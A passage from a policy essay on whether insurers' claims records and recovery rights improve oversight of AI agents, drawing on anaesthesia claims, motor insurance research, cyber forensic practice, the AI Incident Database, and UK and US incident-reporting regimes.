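Death and brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s. This drop may overstate the improvement, because the share also falls if people bring more claims for minor injuries. For example, if severe claims stayed at 56 while minor ones rose from 44 to 125, the severe share would fall from 56% to 31% even though patients were no safer.

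Other evidence suggests the monitors did help. Severe injuries from inadequate breathing became less common in the claims, while difficulty inserting a breathing tube, which monitors would not prevent, stayed about as common. Anaesthetists' insurance premiums also fell significantly after the mid-1980s, which Cheney takes as a sign of fewer severe injuries.

*Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* reports that the death rate from anaesthesia fell by about 80% over 50 years, from one in 2,500 to one in 13,000, but part of that period came before the project began. Randomised trials are also inconclusive. According to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, oximeters reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were too small to detect one. At one death per 13,000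 anaesthetics, a trial with 26,000 patients would have only about two deaths on average.

Trout and colleagues say the project's work "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities". That claim is fair, but nobody can say how much of the reduction was due to the project.

Many of the project's claims files on children did not show why the heart had stopped, so in 1994 the researchers helped create a separate registry. Sixty-three institutions reported nearly 300 cardiac arrests among more than a million anaesthetics, a rate of 2.7 per 10,000. The researchers could not have calculated that rate from the claims database, because insurers did not know how many operations had gone well.

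For AI, the project is good evidence that claims records can reach the right people and change what they do. It provides little evidence on whether recovery rights improve the records, because hospitals and staff already kept notes on their patients. The files also came from the doctors' own insurers, and the reviewers belonged to the profession that had to change. An insurer with a file on an AI developer's mistakes would instead be the developer's opponent, and might prefer to keep the file for its next case rather than share it.

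Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data in a shared incident database. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous government database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

Claims records may also come too late to improve oversight. An anaesthesia claim usually took about five years from injury to closure. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would increase more than 30,000-fold in five years, and lessons from old claims might not apply to the systems then in use. Paying first could shorten the delay. Lakeside Mutual paid Ruth Hale three weeks after her workshop flooded, but its file at that point described a burst pipe and contained nothing about the heating agent.

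### The motor insurers' laboratory

American motor insurers also fund safety research through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings, which gives carmakers a reason to improve designs that score badly. A sister organisation compares insurance claims for different makes and models. Because insurers know how many cars of each model they cover, the organisation can calculate claim rates, which the anaesthetists could not do.

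None of this requires an insurer to prove a defect or recover any money. The institute's work is therefore evidence that insurers can improve safety, but not that recovery rights help them do so.

Trout and colleagues want a similar body to study AI agents and develop ways to make them safer. This could suit insurers that pay victims, because they usually have no policy with the developer that would let them demand changes. These insurers could also lobby for stricter rules, which Trout lists as one way insurers reduce losses. But a research body could compare claim rates the way the motor insurers do only if insurers knew which AI model each customer's agent used.

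### Reports that lawyers keep unwritten

Cyber insurance provides the strongest evidence against the idea that recovery rights produce better records. After a cyberattack, forensic investigators work out how the attacker got in and how to prevent another attack. Their findings can also help people sue the company that was attacked. The company's lawyer commonly hires the investigators, because American law often protects work from disclosure if it was done to help a lawyer give advice or prepare for a lawsuit.

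*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draw on 69 interviews about what happens after a cyberattack. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 people who respond to attacks, 16 people in insurance and five others.

All 23 lawyers interviewed for the legal part of the study said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report. About half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Another investigator had spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want to describe a server as vulnerable in a report.

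Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, a later attacker may exploit one of the six weaknesses left unfixed. The list would then help a claimant prove negligence.

Giving claimants better access to internal reports seems to have made companies less willing to write them. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach. One lawyer said that about 75% of their cases produced written reports before the ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises a law firm's advice to assume that communications with forensic firms will not stay confidential. A strong right to AI developers' internal reports could likewise discourage engineers from writing down that a safeguard was weak, which is much harder to require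 by law than automatic logging.

Cyber insurers mostly accepted the lack of forensic reports. One of the largest in America saw a report in fewer than 5% of claims. A cyber policy often pays for lawsuits against the customer as well as the customer's own losses, so a report that damages the customer's case could cost the insurer money. An insurer that covers only the victim would want the report, but it would probably be an opponent of the company it was asking.

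Interviews cannot show how common these practices are or how much harm they do. Most of the lawyers thought companies were just as likely to follow spoken recommendations as written ones, though a sizable minority disagreed. Even if the majority is right, other companies and insurers cannot learn from advice that nobody wrote down.

A developer has a similar reason to keep fewer logs. Lakeside would recover $24,000 on average with the heating agent's log but would drop the claim without it. Over 100 similar claims, the developer would expect to pay $2.4 million if it kept the logs and nothing if it did not. Some developers would still keep them because their logs usually clear them of blame. But recovery rights alone give many developers a reason to record less, so better records depend on laws or contracts that require them.

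Settlements can also keep good records from reaching anyone else. Suppose the developer offers Lakeside $30,000 to settle and keep the log confidential. That is more than the $24,000 Lakeside expects from pursuing the claim, and it saves the legal costs, so Lakeside should accept. Other property managers using the same agent would not learn what the log shows. The Florida Autopilot jury saw Tesla's crash data only because the victims had turned down a confidential settlement.

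Insurers could require the kind of forensic report that Trout and colleagues recommend for large claims before settling with a developer, and send an anonymized version to a shared database. A developer would probably pay less to settle on those terms, so a single insurer has little reason to insist on them.

### Harms that never become claims

Even perfect claims files would give a distorted picture of how AI systems fail. Cheney notes that some injured patients never file a claim and that some people file one without any apparent injury. The gaps would be larger for AI, because insurance covers fewer of the harms.

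| Invented example | Why no insurer has a file |
|---|---|
| A hiring tool unfairly rejects 5,000 applicants | Policies seldom cover a lost chance of work |
| A booking agent costs a traveller $400 | The traveller has no insurance |
| A shopping agent overpays by $3 for each of a million customers | Each loss is too small to claim |
| A triage system delays a patient's treatment | Nobody connects the delay with the system |
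| A heating agent almost lets a pipe freeze, but a neighbour notices | There is no loss |

The shopping agent's mistakes cost $3 million in total, more than the insurers in the *Blackbaud* case were trying to recover. A regulator that relied on claims could overlook both those mistakes and the hiring tool, and spend its time on burst pipes.

Claim counts can also make a widely used system look more dangerous than it is. On these figures, an agent with 20 claims among a million users is much safer than one with five claims among a thousand. Insurers often don't know the number of users, so a regulator would have to get it from developers.

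The AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about harm from AI, includes many cases that insurers never see. Its founders hoped developers would learn from one another's failures, as airlines do from accident reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents recorded by March 2025, with 4,743 related reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of those reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and none of the five had enough technical detail for others to learn from.

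Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same company developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Journalists and volunteer editors chose what went into the database, so these percentages are weak evidence about AI harms in general, but they do suggest that publicity alone rarely gets a company to explain itself.

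Insurers might get fuller responses from companies than individual users do, because an insurer that has paid a thousand people could have more influence than any of them. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when they have harmed an organisation than when they have harmed individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted people, but started an official inquiry within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation. Insurers could do little about incidents in which nobody can identify the developer or deployer, which made up 9.4% of the database. Of these, 80% involved *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, audio or video).

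Richards and colleagues also describe the first accident in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae, an outside researcher, identified 24 sources of risk in the case, including organisational and cultural ones. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published detailed reports, which do not exist for most incidents in the database.

### Regulators that don't wait for a claim

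Britain plans to have two bodies examine accidents involving self-driving cars, and neither will need to wait for a claim. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still working out how both would operate.

The first is a regulator for vehicles already on the road, a role that two existing agencies will probably share. It will check that each vehicle continues to drive safely and legally throughout its life. It can investigate a car that runs a red light or stops on a pedestrian crossing, even if nobody is hurt. A company that ignores its demands for information commits an offence. The regulator can also interview staff, search premises with a warrant, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. An insurer would usually have to sue to get comparable evidence, and could not take an unsafe car off the road even if it won.

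The second body will be inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more of them. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". The inspectors can examine near misses and look for patterns across many vehicles. They can demand evidence, but their recommendations will not be binding. Air, rail and marine accident investigators already work this way in Britain.

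US states have begun to require incident reports from the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines are far shorter than a recovery suit, which can take years. But both laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, so neither would require a small software company to report an incident such as a burst pipe. The EU AI Act will require reports of more ordinary injuries, but only those involving high-risk systems.

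Reporting laws also depend on developers to notice and admit incidents. Insurers can help because victims bring them losses that a developer may not know about or want to disclose. The Department for Transport expects the British regulator to use police reports, camera data and complaints from the public. Insurers could add a short notice whenever they pay a claim involving a self-driving car. These notices would be useful even if the insurer never tried to recover its money.

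### Using one log for both purposes

Laws often keep no-blame findings out of court so that witnesses will speak openly. An engineer who knows that an insurer may quote the interview in a lawsuit will probably consult a lawyer first and say less. The cyber interviews suggest that this concern is realistic. No-blame investigators may also recommend a change that would prevent future accidents even if nobody was negligent in not making it earlier, and a jury could mistake the recommendation for proof of fault.

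A log can serve both claims and oversight if the law separates the facts from the analysis. For aviation accidents, for example, American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on causes from lawsuits for damages but lets courts use its investigators' factual reports. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar division for cyberattacks. Incident investigations would be confidential whether or not a lawyer ran them, but companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis.

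A law on AI accidents could divide the records in this way:

| Record | Insurer and victim | Regulator | No-blame inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of what the system did | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test results and earlier complaints | If needed to prove a defect | Yes | Yes |
| Staff interviews with the inspector | No | No | Yes |
| The inspector's opinion on the cause | May read it, but not use it in court | May read it, but not use it to punish | Publishes it |

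If interviews were protected from use in claims, the insurer would lose some useful evidence, since a frank interview might prove negligence. But without that protection, the interview might never take place or might reveal very little.

Britain intends to separate its regulator and its inspectors more strictly. The regulator will not be able to get evidence from the inspectors, and each body will normally collect its own. The inspectors may use evidence that other regulators already hold, to spare companies duplicate requests. The government has not decided when courts may see the inspectors' evidence.

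British accident investigators can withhold physical material as well as personal information. If inspectors removed a car's only recorder and applied the same rule, the insurer might be unable to get a log that would have been available without the investigation. The inspectors should therefore copy the log for the insurer and the victim before they begin. South Korea's committee can already pass on recorder data.

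### Stopping harm as it happens

Records kept for claims are used to explain accidents after they happen. Preventing harm while a system is running requires checking each action in time to stop it. A safety filter can block a dangerous command and keep no record of it, so good monitoring does not always produce a log. A company can also keep complete logs that nobody reads until someone files a claim.

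In the Harrow Cycles example, the log would have helped Lakeside work out why an agent had wrongly refunded 400 customers, but it would not have saved any of the $60,000. Pausing refunds automatically after 20 in a day until a person had checked them could have limited the loss to $3,000. An alert alone would have been less reliable, because Harrow's accounting software did send one and nobody read it. However, with a pause, customers whose parcels really were lost might wait longer for refunds after a week in which the courier lost many parcels.

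Claims records can help a company decide where to put such checks. Anaesthetists used old files to learn which patients were dying and why, and then required monitors that could warn staff in time to act. If claims from 50 shops showed that wrong refunds tended to follow software updates, a shop could set a lower refund limit for the first few days after each update. Harrow's insurer could make that limit a condition of the next policy, and a regulator could require it of uninsured shops.
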